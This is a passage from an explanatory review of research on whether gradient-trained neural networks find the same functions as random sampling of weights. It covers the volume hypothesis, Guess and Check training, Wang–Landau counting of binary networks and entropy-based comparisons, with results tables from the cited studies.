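Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so it is not obvious why it should reach functions about as often as random sampling does. Mingard and colleagues suggest that functions with larger regions of weight space also tend to have larger basins of attraction. They also consider an argument from statistical physics. If gradient descent includes a little random noise, equally strong in every direction, and runs for long enough, it reaches an equilibrium in which the probability of a function is

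$$P(f) \propto e^{\,s(f)-\beta E(f)} .$$

Here $s(f)$ is the logarithm of the volume of weights that compute *f*, $E(f)$ is the loss, and β sets how strongly the loss counts. Among functions with equal loss, only the volume matters, as in $P_B$.

They are wary of this argument because the noise in SGD is stronger in some directions than in others, and because reaching equilibrium may take impractically long. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) raises the same two difficulties: even a version of gradient descent designed to sample from the posterior would need unrealistically long runs, and SGD also departs from the posterior on small scales. Training stopped for most of the networks in the experiments the first time they fitted the data.

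For this reason, Mingard and colleagues think the "arrival of the frequent" in RNA evolution may be a better analogy. This effect concerns which shapes a population reaches first, so it doesn't require an equilibrium. They also cite natural RNA as a case where random sampling predicts the outcome of a complicated search. They call the analogy intriguing but say it needs further work.

The analogy suits the way they stopped training, but one of their results fits the equilibrium argument better. When they trained with cross-entropy loss for another 64 passes after the network had stopped making mistakes, the function probabilities moved closer to $P_B$. They suggest that the extra time may bring the optimiser nearer to its long-run average. The order of arrival alone would give no reason to expect this shift towards $P_B$.

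Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, proposed a more careful equilibrium argument to explain the match. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the weights spread more slowly than in ordinary diffusion because some regions are hard to get into or out of. Within a region, the weights settle into a local steady state whose distribution is a tempered version of the posterior, where the data have more or less influence depending on how accessible the region is. The theory assumes long runs and large batches, so it applies more naturally to the networks that kept training than to those that stopped at the first perfect pass.

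### Networks of finite width

*Beyond NNGP* (2026) explains that in an infinitely wide network, which the Gaussian process describes, the hidden layers compute the same features whatever the training data. Real networks have finite width, and adapting their features to the data is one of the main things they do. Their Bayesian predictions differ systematically from those of the Gaussian process. SGD can therefore match the Gaussian process without quite matching random sampling of the same finite network.

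How trained finite networks compare with infinite ones depends on their design. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared them on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Infinite fully connected networks were more accurate than trained finite ones, though averaging the predictions of several finite networks closed the gap. But trained convolutional networks that average their features over the whole image were more accurate than their infinite counterparts. Large learning rates and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, are both common in practice, and both broke the correspondence between finite and infinite networks.

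Mingard and colleagues avoided the approximation in one small system, the seven-input ReLU network, by sampling $P_B$ directly. They drew ten billion weight settings, kept those that gave the right output for 32 of the 128 possible inputs, and counted how often each function appeared. For all seven target functions they tried, the sampled probabilities correlated with $P_{\text{SGD}}$ and were similar in size. With cross-entropy loss, SGD reached the most probable functions about twice as often as sampling did. The targets had to be fairly simple for enough random networks to fit the data, so the test covers only cases where the bias is strong.

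Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether trained networks follow the prior when it changes. They used their two tanh networks, one with a stronger simplicity bias than the other. To predict the complexity of the learned function, they multiplied $P(K)$, the probability that random weights give a function of complexity *K*, by the chance that such a function fits *m* training examples:

$$P(K|S) \propto P(K)\,\bigl(1-\epsilon(K)\bigr)^m .$$

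Here ε(*K*) is the error rate of the functions of complexity *K* that are closest to the target, and the second factor is averaged over the five closest. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. The prediction captured the main trends for both networks, across targets of different complexity and training sets of different sizes. This test is coarser than comparing individual functions, but it shows that changing the prior changes what SGD learns.

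For larger networks, researchers can sample the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the probability surface. Given enough time, the particle visits each region in proportion to its probability. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes the method as the gold standard for neural networks but highly impractical. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, using 512 specialised chips and as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They obtained 720 samples from three independent chains.

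They averaged the predictions of these posterior samples and compared them with the average of 50 networks trained with SGD. The two averages gave the same top answer for 91.5% of test images. One chain agreed with the other two on 94.0%, which is about the best match one could expect. A single trained network, which is one draw from $P_{\text{SGD}}$ rather than an average over it, agreed on only 85.5%. On blurred or otherwise corrupted images, agreement between the two averages fell to 79.3%, compared with 86.0% between chains. The trained networks were also more accurate on these images, at 77.0% against 70.9% for the posterior samples.

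This comparison also has limits. The posterior gave some probability to networks that nearly, but not perfectly, fit the training data. With 10,000 test images, no function would appear twice, so Izmailov and colleagues could compare only predictions. The chains made similar predictions but differed in some of their weights, and they could all have missed an important region.

The earlier paper *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reported that the posterior predicted worse than SGD for similar networks, and Mingard and colleagues cite it as evidence of larger differences at finite width. Izmailov and colleagues traced the effect mostly to data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images, which Bayes' rule can't easily accommodate. Without augmentation, the posterior average was more accurate than ordinary training.

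Recent theory also suggests that the answer depends on a network's depth and width. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) examines the volume hypothesis, the claim that weight settings that generalise well occupy most of the volume of settings that fit the data. It proves the hypothesis for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, when the network is deep compared with its width, and reports a stark contrast with wide networks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, so whether it holds would depend on the target as well as the network.

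### Small test sets and small differences

Mingard and colleagues could not use many more than 100 test inputs, because doubling the number of inputs roughly squares the number of training runs needed. A function with a probability of 1 in 100 on one set of images would have a probability of about 1 in 10,000 on a set twice as large. They repeated the digit experiment with a second set of 100 images and found similar agreement. If errors on different images remain nearly independent, the probabilities for a larger set follow from those for smaller ones, but they tested this only for digits.

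Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why networks with far more weights than training examples generalise at all from the question of how to improve a network that already generalises. A function picked at random, with equal probability, from all those that fit the training digits would get about half of the test images wrong, whereas both training and sampling got about 2% wrong. They conclude that the parameter-function map mainly explains why such networks generalise at all, and that optimisers and their settings add second-order differences.

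By that standard, even the networks trained on random labels generalised, since an error of 13.4% is far below 50%. Predicting which function a network will learn is harder, and second-order differences can determine which one it learns. The tests also favour easy tasks, because a function must turn up repeatedly before researchers can measure its probability by counting. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the optimiser may have more influence on tasks with higher error rates, where counting soon becomes impossible.

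## Training by guessing instead of by gradient descent

When the training set is very small, researchers can draw all of a real network's weights at random, again and again, until a setting fits the data, so they don't need the Gaussian process approximation. This method, called Guess and Check, produces networks that do far better than chance on new images, but well-tuned gradient descent produces considerably better ones in the same experiments.

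### Drawing networks until one fits

*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) lists the steps:

1. Choose a small tolerance for the training loss.
2. Draw all the weights at random, without looking at the training data.
3. Compute the training loss.
4. If the loss is within the tolerance, return the network. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In the image classifier experiments, a network passes the test in step 4 if it classifies every training image correctly. A failed try doesn't affect the next one, so the method has no learning rate and follows no path through weight space.

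Guess and Check samples exactly from the random-sampling posterior $P_B(f|S)$. Let *p* be the probability that one random draw fits the training set, the quantity written $P(S)$ above. For the method to return a function *f* on try *t*, the first *t* − 1 draws must fail and the next must compute *f*. If *f* fits the data, this happens with probability $(1-p)^{t-1}P(f)$. Adding up over all possible values of *t* gives

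$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{t-1}P(f) = \frac{P(f)}{p} = P_B(f|S).$$

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, point out that training by guessing is rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution by discarding samples that fail a condition.

If a random network fits all the labels with probability *p*, finding one that fits takes 1/*p* tries on average. With 32 yes-or-no labels, and an independent one-in-two chance of getting each right, *p* is 2<sup>−32</sup> and the average is about 4.3 billion tries. A computer that tests a million networks per second would need about 72 minutes. With 100 such labels, it would need about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> years. With 32 labels and ten equally likely classes, the average would be 10<sup>32</sup> tries.

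Map bias makes random networks produce some labellings of *n* images much more often than others, whereas coin flips would produce all 2<sup>*n*</sup> equally often. The average labelling still has a probability of exactly 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, because the probabilities add up to 1, so map bias can make a task either easier or harder to fit by guessing than it would be with coin flips. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, note that random networks often give the same answer to every image, which can never fit a training set with two classes.

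### The volume hypothesis

Before the guessing experiments, *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) proposed that good solutions have much larger basins of attraction than bad ones. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reported training one image network with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free methods. All 13 methods produced networks that generalised far better than a linear model, which suggested that the shape of the loss surface matters more than the choice of optimiser.

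In 2022, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the idea with Guess and Check in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks generalise because of differences in volume, with "good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes" (as quoted in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*).

According to the slides for their talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. It had to separate two classes of images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), given 2 to 32 training images. They drew each weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1. They showed that this network can fit its training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, so guessing could have found very bad solutions. The guessed networks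 nevertheless did much better than linear models, and about as well as SGD-trained networks with the same training loss.

The comparison at equal loss needs some explanation. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss on one image is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right),$$

where *m* is the score for the correct class minus the score for the other one. Once *m* is positive for every training image, multiplying the last layer's weights by a large number brings the loss as close to zero as one likes without changing a single answer. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights of each layer to a standard size before computing the loss, then sorted the networks into bins by loss and compared guessing with SGD within each bin. Their slides say that without the bins SGD would do "much much better", because most guessed networks have a high loss.

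Comparing within bins is a reasonable way to test whether SGD tends to find the better functions among those with the same loss. But it leaves out whatever SGD gains by reducing the loss further after the network has fitted every label. Guessing could therefore be about as accurate as SGD within each bin and still be worse overall.

Chiang and colleagues also tried larger training sets and more classes, using two searches that don't need gradients. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy Search looks for improvements near the best weights found so far. The networks found by both searches generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. As stated in the slides, these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis. Both searches move step by step from a starting point, so like SGD they could favour some solutions for reasons other than volume.

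*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* objects to the hypothesis itself, calling volume either tautological or ill-defined as a basic explanation. How well a solution generalises depends on the correct answers for new examples as well as on the training set. If we reversed the correct labels of all the test images, every region of weight space would keep its volume, but the solutions that had generalised well would now generalise badly. A bias towards simple functions can be defined without reference to new examples, and it leads to good generalisation when the correct function is simple.

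### Starting SGD from weights of a suitable size

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiments and found that SGD had started from weights that were too large. Large weights give large scores, and the slope of the loss falls from about 0.27 when *m* is 1 to about two billionths when *m* is 20. A network that starts with such large scores therefore stops learning almost as soon as it gets every training image right, even if those images lie close to a boundary where its answers would change. Engineers normally use Kaiming initialisation, which scales the starting weights to suit the size of each layer.

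The scale does not affect guessing, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network without offsets does not change its yes-or-no answers. Peleg and Hein used each method to collect 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. The last row of the table comes from a separate run with 500 networks.

| How the network was found | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
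| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, Kaiming initialisation | 96.3% |
| SGD, started from guessed networks that already fitted | 95% |

SGD closely matches guessing in the first two rows, but when it starts from suitable weights, its error is only 3.7%, compared with 17.2% for guessing. Because of the bias of the map, guessing still does far better than the 50% error expected if all the functions that fit were equally probable. These results are consistent with the volume hypothesis if it claims only that a typical network that fits the training data does much better than chance, but they contradict the stronger claim that such a network does as well as a trained one.

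The last row of the table shows most directly that SGD favors some functions that fit the training images over others. The guessed networks classified every training image correctly before SGD began, and their accuracy on new images averaged 82.5%. SGD improved nearly all of them, and they ended up about as accurate as networks that had started from ordinary random weights.

These functions had the same number of training errors but different losses, and SGD ran for 60 passes through the data, lowering the loss even after the fit was perfect. Part of the gap therefore comes from selection for lower loss. Peleg and Hein also looked at networks with Kaiming initialisation after a single pass, when their losses were still similar to those of guessed networks. Among networks in the same loss bin, those trained by SGD were still more accurate, so lower loss doesn't explain the whole difference.

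This seems to conflict with the Gaussian process comparison, in which training and sampling made nearly the same number of errors, but that experiment used 10,000 training images instead of 16. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* finds that SGD's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows.

### Wider and deeper networks

Wider networks often generalise better. Chiang and colleagues reported that this was also true of networks found by guessing, which would mean that good solutions take up a larger share of the volume in a wider network. Peleg and Hein attribute the reported improvement to how Chiang and colleagues rescaled the loss.

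Chiang and colleagues' rescaling amounts to dividing a network's score by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms, each of which is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. This measure can grow with width even when the function does not become steeper. For example, a layer that passes on 100 signals unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 10 but does not stretch its input. Networks of different widths can therefore fall in the same loss bin even if their training images lie at different distances from a boundary.

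Peleg and Hein divided by an estimate of the steepest slope of the score instead,

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\max_z \lVert\nabla g(z)\rVert},$$

where $g$ is the difference between the two class scores and the maximum runs over the training and test images. If the denominator were the true maximum over all possible images, the size of this ratio would be a distance that an image can safely move without changing the network's answer. With this measure, guessed networks in a given bin became less accurate as width increased, the opposite of the earlier result.

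Because the conclusion depends heavily on the measure, Peleg and Hein rely mainly on plain test accuracy. They varied LeNet from 269 to 43,746 weights on the digits, and ran similar tests with a fully connected network and a small residual convolutional network (ResNet). For each training set they collected 100 fitting networks by each method, and they averaged the results over four training sets of each size. With SGD, test accuracy clearly improved as the networks got wider. With guessing, it stayed about the same, apart from a slight early improvement for LeNet on the colour photographs, and the probability that a random network fitted the data hardly changed either. This agrees with the Gaussian process limit for wide networks. The benefit of extra width in these experiments therefore came from SGD.

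Adding layers, by contrast, made guessing worse, while SGD got worse or stayed the same. Because both methods tended to get worse, Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture. With random weights, deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training data, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that these networks produce more complex functions. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues showed that deep random ReLU networks more often give the same answer for every input, which could also explain why they are less likely to fit two classes. Peleg and Hein still expect depth to help when there is enough data.

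Most of their training sets had at most 32 digits or 24 photographs. Telling 0 from 7 is easy enough that they could use up to 128 digits, and they found the same trends. If random networks guessed each label by a coin flip, fitting 128 labels would take about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> tries. They still found networks that fit, which shows how strongly the map favours some labellings. But guessing can fit this many labels only when the task is this easy.

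### From a probable target to a small training set

Buzaglo and colleagues prove that guessing generalises well under certain conditions. They assume that a small network, the teacher, labels every input correctly, and they guess the weights of a larger network, the student. Their argument links the number of training examples needed to $\tilde p$, the probability that a random student computes the same function as the teacher.

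Since each guess is independent of the data, we can imagine listing the random students before collecting a training set. On average, one in every $1/\tilde p$ students computes the teacher's function. Such a student fits any training set the teacher labels, so Guess and Check typically stops within roughly the first $1/\tilde p$ entries. In effect, it chooses from a fixed list of about that length.

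Now take a student on the list that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of all inputs. It fits *N* random examples with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is below $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. The probability that any such student on the list fits is therefore at most about $e^{-\varepsilon N}/\tilde p$. This is small once εN is well above $-\ln \tilde p$. With the details filled in, a guessed network has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

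$$N > \frac{-\ln \tilde p + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The number of weights in the student affects this formula only through $\tilde p$, so the remaining step is to show that a large student computes a small teacher's function often enough.

Suppose that each weight is drawn uniformly from *Q* values, including zero. A student can copy the teacher by using a few of its units in the same way and setting the outgoing weights of the rest to zero. The incoming weights of those unused units are then redundant and can take any value. Buzaglo and colleagues compare this to descriptions that stop at the word "END". Anything can follow that word, so a short description takes up a large share of all strings.

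For example, take a teacher with 10 inputs and 3 hidden units, and a student with the same inputs and 1,000 hidden units, both without offsets. The student has 11,000 weights, but only 30 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights need particular values for it to copy the teacher. With 16 possible values per weight, $\tilde p$ is at least 16<sup>−1,030</sup>. About 29,000 examples then guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence. A standard bound that counts all 11,000 weights would require about 305,000. The search might take 10<sup>1,240</sup> tries, which is too many to run, so the theorem describes what guessing would find only in principle.

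The required number of examples still grows with the student's width, because every unused unit has to be switched off. In deeper networks, each unused unit adds more to this number because it has many outgoing weights. Giving each unit a single scaling factor, as some common designs do, reduces the number of examples needed, because setting that factor to zero switches off the whole unit.

Nobody knows whether real image tasks have a teacher small enough for the theorem to be useful. Buzaglo and colleagues consider ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on which a network called ResNet18 has an error of roughly 30%. They estimate that the theorem could account for that error if the teacher had an eighth as many channels in each layer as ResNet18, or about 241,000 weights in total. They can't check whether such a teacher exists, because gradient descent often fails to find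 good solutions in networks that small, even when those solutions exist.

The theorem implies that, among functions that fit the data equally well, those with high error have a small combined share of $P_B(f|S)$, which falls exponentially as examples are added. It does not determine how often SGD reaches them. Buzaglo and colleagues note that an optimiser that generalises badly would need a strong preference for this small set. The theorem doesn't rule out such a preference, or the opposite preference, which Peleg and Hein observed, for functions that generalise better than is typical.

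Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the argument to deep ReLU networks whose weights vary continuously between two limits. An exact copy of the teacher then has probability zero, so they count students whose weights are close enough to compute nearly the same function. If a network of width *w* and depth *d* can produce the labels, and the guessed network has width *W* and depth *D*, the error with *n* examples is at most of order *wdWD*/*n*, apart from logarithmic factors. A fully connected network of that size has about *W*<sup>2</sup>*D* weights, so this bound is much smaller than one based on the number of weights when *w* and *d* are small.

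Their result also covers training sets with some wrong labels, which the guessed network has to reproduce. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the limit on the error approaches that fraction times *W*, again apart from logarithmic factors. For a network 100 units wide with 1% wrong labels, the limit is around 1, which guarantees nothing. The limit is lower for small networks with very few wrong labels.

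### Where width hurts guessing and depth helps

At a fixed number of examples, both guarantees become empty as the student gets wider. This does not show that guessing itself fails, but *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, by Alexander and colleagues, proves that it does in matrix factorisation, where guessing falls to chance level as the network gets wider. This is the first case in which anyone has proved guessing worse than gradient descent. Guessing improves as the network gets deeper, and becomes perfect in the limit.

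In matrix factorisation, the weights form several matrices, and the network's output is their product. The training data give partial information about an unknown matrix, such as some of its entries, and the task is to fill in the rest. The study covers versions with and without a non-linear activation between the matrices. The two limits are easiest to explain without the activation, when every weight is drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero.

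With two factors, each entry of the product is a sum with as many terms as the network has hidden units. In a very wide network, the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so keeping only the guesses that match the known entries does not improve predictions of the unknown ones.

Multiplying many random matrices of fixed width has the opposite effect. The product stretches one direction far more than the others, so its columns are nearly multiples of one another and the matrix is close to rank one. For example, if a two-by-two matrix has 2 and 4 in its top row and 3 in the lower left corner, and its columns are multiples of each other, the missing entry must be 6. A very deep guessed network that matches the three known entries will almost always put a number close to 6 there. It therefore generalises almost perfectly if the unknown matrix has rank one, but the same bias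 leads to a wrong answer if the missing entry is 5.

The accuracy of image classifiers found by guessing did not fall to chance as Peleg and Hein widened the networks. A likely reason is that a wide random network tends to give similar images similar scores, so the correct labels for some images carry information about others. The columns of a matrix lack this similarity, because each corresponds to a separate input that shares nothing with the rest.

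Adding layers also had opposite effects, improving guesses of rank-one matrices but worsening guesses about small sets of images. In both cases, the added layers change which functions random weights commonly produce, and this helps guessing only if the change favours functions close to the correct one.

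## Measuring how much weight space good solutions occupy

With 600 training images in ten equally likely classes, Guess and Check would need about 10<sup>600</sup> tries if every label were a random guess. To avoid this, some researchers send a random walk through weight space and work out how much of that space lies at each level of accuracy. Others start from one trained network and measure how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. In the random-walk experiments, gradient descent rarely matched the typical network that fits the data, sometimes doing better and sometimes worse.

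### Three different volumes

The word "volume" has three meanings in this research:

- The *local volume* of a trained network is the size of the region around it in which its behaviour, or its training loss, stays nearly the same.
- The *volume of a function* is the total size of all the regions where the network computes that function, wherever they lie. Expressed as a probability, this is the prior $P(f)$.
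- The *volume at a given accuracy* is the total size of all the regions where the network fits the training data and gets a given share of test images right. It usually combines a great many functions.

These can point in different directions. Suppose the weight settings that fit some training set divide up like this, in arbitrary units:

| | Separate regions | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
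| Function A, which generalises well | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Function B, which generalises badly | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 other functions that generalise well | 1 per function | 0.02 | 20 |

The network with the largest local volume computes function A. The most probable function is B, which occupies 10 of the 35 units of volume. But the functions that generalise well together occupy the other 25, so a random draw generalises well 71% of the time.

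The volume hypothesis concerns how much weight space is occupied by all networks of a given accuracy, whereas the random-sampling posterior $P_B(f|S)$ depends on how much each individual function occupies. Comparing accuracies can still show that random sampling fails to predict training. If random networks that fit the training data are typically 75% accurate on test images and trained ones 85%, $P_B$ and the training probability $P_{\text{OPT}}$ must differ. Equal accuracies would not prove that they match, since two sets of networks can make the same number of mistakes on different images.

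### Counting networks with a random walk

Physicists developed the Wang–Landau algorithm to count how many arrangements of a system have each energy. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko used it to count networks in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so the volume is a number of weight settings. Their base network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2<sup>75,958</sup>, or about 10<sup>22,866</sup>, possible settings.

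Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of settings that classify *A* training images and *Q* test images correctly. The algorithm estimates it as follows:

1. Start from some setting of the weights. Set the estimate of $g$ to 1 for every pair $(A,Q)$, set a visit counter for each pair to zero, and let a correction factor *c* equal e, about 2.7.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new pair $(A',Q')$.
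3. Move to the new setting with probability
$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$
and otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for the current pair by *c*, and add one to its counter.
5. When all the counters are nearly equal (typically, when the lowest is at least 80% of the average), reset them to zero and replace *c* by its square root.
6. Stop when *c* is almost exactly 1. Pakman and colleagues stopped once its natural logarithm had fallen to 2<sup>−17</sup>, or about 0.000008.

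Suppose one pair has 1,000 times as many settings as another. An ordinary random walk would spend about 1,000 times as long at the first pair. Once the estimates have the right ratio, the walk accepts only one in 1,000 proposals to move from the rare pair to the common one, but accepts every proposal in the other direction. As a result, it spends equal time at both. If the estimate for a pair is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and each visit raises the estimate. The correction factor makes large adjustments at first and smaller ones later.

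The walk gives only ratios between counts, but these are enough to find the test accuracy that most of the fitting networks share. To save time, Pakman and colleagues considered only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-point range around the peak. They split this range into overlapping parts and ran a separate walk in each, occasionally swapping settings between walks. For the base network and 300 digits, four walks covered accuracies from 62.0% to 71.9%. The researchers then shifted the four curves up or down until the overlapping parts agreed. Runs with 300 or 600 images took 11 to 27 days.

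In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) had already applied the algorithm to binary networks, but they counted weight settings only by training loss. Their counts show how hard a dataset is to fit, but not how well the networks that fit it generalise.

### Results for 30, 300 and 600 training images

Pakman and colleagues tested three networks on all ten classes of handwritten digits and of Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures. The networks were a base model, a version with an extra convolutional layer, and a version with twice as many hidden units. Among weight settings that fit every training image, the number with a given test accuracy fell so steeply on either side of its peak that a random draw would almost certainly land near the peak. The test accuracy at the peak is therefore what Guess and Check would achieve if anyone could run it for long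 enough.

For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a method that keeps a continuous version of each weight and uses only its sign when computing the network's output. "SGD" here means training on small batches with the Adam optimiser, and "GD" means using the whole training set at each step. The base network had these accuracies on new digits:

| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | GD |
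|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

The next table gives the advantage of training over random sampling for every network, in percentage points, with SGD first and GD second.

| Task and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 27.4 / 30.2 | 11.7 / 16.6 | 6.7 / 13.5 |
| Digits, deeper | 16.7 / 25.7 | 6.5 / 8.3 | 7.1 / 12.6 |
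| Digits, wider | 27.1 / 28.6 | 14.9 / 15.4 | 10.2 / 11.9 |
| Clothing, base | 24.6 / 27.1 | 7.3 / 14.4 | 8.4 / 9.1 |
| Clothing, deeper | 17.5 / 21.2 | 6.1 / 11.3 | 6.8 / 5.4 |
| Clothing, wider | 25.6 / 27.8 | 14.9 / 15.5 | 11.7 / 11.5 |

The gap is much smaller with 600 images than with 30, but it is still 5.4 to 13.5 points. It grew from 300 to 600 images in four of the twelve comparisons: both comparisons for the deeper network on digits, and the SGD comparisons for the base and deeper networks on clothing. These increases may be noise, since the trained networks' accuracies have reported margins of up to several points. Some of the decreases over the same range are no larger, so they may be noise too.

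The gap also narrows partly because both methods have fewer errors left as accuracy rises, which limits how large the difference between them can be. On digits, the base network made 1.7 times as many errors with random sampling as with GD when it had 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many when it had 600. This ratio rose for all three networks on digits and fell for all three on clothing, so the clothing results are better evidence that random sampling is catching up with training.

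Pakman and colleagues explain the trend by how much the networks that fit the training images vary in test accuracy. With few images, they vary widely, and gradient descent reaches unusually good ones. With more images, the accuracies cluster more tightly, which the team observed for every network and dataset, and the typical fitting network comes closer to the trained ones. The team didn't measure how rare the trained networks' accuracy is among networks that fit. For the base network with 300 digits, the walks stopped at a test accuracy of 71.9%, well below the averages for SGD and GD.

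GD was more accurate than SGD in 16 of the 18 cases, so the randomness of small batches can't explain the advantage of training here. The wider network also had a higher typical accuracy than the base network in five of six cases, whereas Peleg and Hein found that width didn't help guessing. Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the particular networks and datasets.

### Treating the network as a molecule

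Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, found the opposite for most of the networks they tested. The typical network that fitted the data was as good as the ones SGD found, or better. Their networks had ordinary continuous weights. They treated each weight as the coordinate of an atom in an imaginary molecule and the training loss as the molecule's energy. The entropy $S(L,a)$ is then the logarithm of the volume of weight space with training loss *L* and test accuracy *a*. A random draw from the weights with loss *L* has an average accuracy of

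$$\langle A\rangle(L) = \frac{\int_0^1 a\, e^{S(L,a)}\,da}{\int_0^1 e^{S(L,a)}\,da}.$$

They compared this average, or the accuracy at which the entropy peaks, with the mean accuracy of many SGD runs at the same training loss. They used a Wang–Landau walk for the smallest networks and, for larger ones, a version that moves all the weights at once, like a simulation of moving molecules. As a check, they confirmed that networks with a high training loss were about as accurate as random guessing, at about 50% on a two-class task and about 10% on a ten-class task.

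On a task with two interleaved spirals of coloured points, the typical solution beat SGD by a large margin in all eight experiments. It also did better at predicting house prices, recognising digits and classifying small colour photographs. The advantage was slight or absent on a task that Yang and colleagues describe as language modelling, in which a small trainable network predicted an electrical property of polymers from the output of a fixed language model for chemical formulas. On a version of the spiral task with continuous outputs, the advantage shrank as the network got wider and was gone at 1,000 units per layer. Yang and colleagues trained the networks in this last test with Adam because SGD did much worse.

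Like Pakman and colleagues, they measured the volume at a given accuracy, so the two sets of results ought to be comparable. Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data, and place the experiments with continuous weights in the "high sample regime". But the digit experiment of Yang and colleagues used only 250 training images and the first spiral task only 40 points. The number of examples alone therefore can't explain why typical solutions win in one study and lose in the other. The number of examples per weight fits better:

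| Task | Training examples | Weights | Examples per weight | Typical solution compared with trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Yang and colleagues | 250 | 362 | 0.69 | Better |
| Coloured spirals | 40 | 116 | 0.34 | Better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | 0.11 | Better |
| Colour photographs | 2,500 | 43,604 | 0.06 | Better |
| Polymers | about 450 | 38,501 | 0.01 | Slightly better or equal |
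| Digits, base network of Pakman and colleagues | 600 | 75,958 | 0.008 | Worse |
| Spiral with continuous outputs, widest network | 250 | over 1 million | below 0.0003 | About equal |

The pattern is only suggestive, because the networks differ in other ways, above all in whether their weights are binary, and the last row doesn't continue the trend. An experiment that used the same method throughout and varied the number of examples and the number of weights separately could settle whether the pattern holds.

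Yang and colleagues argue that SGD finds good solutions without special help because they occupy a large volume. This reasonably explains why training generalises at all. But their results suggest that training does not follow random sampling closely, except in wide networks. An optimiser that chose solutions in proportion to their volume would have matched the typical solution, and theirs fell short of it in narrower networks. The agreement at 1,000 units per layer is consistent with the close match that Mingard and colleagues reported for networks of about that width.

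A follow-up, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), suggests that two networks with the same test accuracy can lie in parts of weight space that respond very differently to further training. It compares networks that had learned arithmetic with remainders, some trained with AdamW (a variant of Adam) and some sampled at high entropy. After both kinds memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks still had a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while the AdamW networks had dropped to about 75%.

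### Good solutions in rare clusters

Local volume and total volume favour different solutions in the binary perceptron, a single unit whose weights are all +1 or −1. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) studied it with methods from statistical physics in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*. Nearly all of its solutions are isolated, so reaching the nearest other solution means flipping a sizeable share of the weights. Yet simple learning algorithms land in rare regions where solutions lie close together. When another perceptron supplied the correct labels, the solutions in these clusters made fewer errors on new inputs than typical solutions did.

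They saw something similar in a multilayer binary network trained on handwritten digits. After training, they repeatedly moved the weights at random from one perfect solution to a neighbouring one. The later solutions generalised worse than the one the algorithm had found.

*Binary perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) proved part of this picture for a symmetric version, in which the weighted sum for each example has to lie within a fixed distance of zero. If there are few enough examples per weight, a connected cluster containing only an exponentially small fraction of the solutions stretches all the way across weight space. A fast algorithm finds a solution in such a cluster with high probability, although random sampling would almost never do so.

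Pakman and colleagues also used networks with binary weights, so clusters like these might explain some of gradient descent's advantage in their experiments. They caution that binary networks differ from the usual continuous ones.

### The region around one trained network

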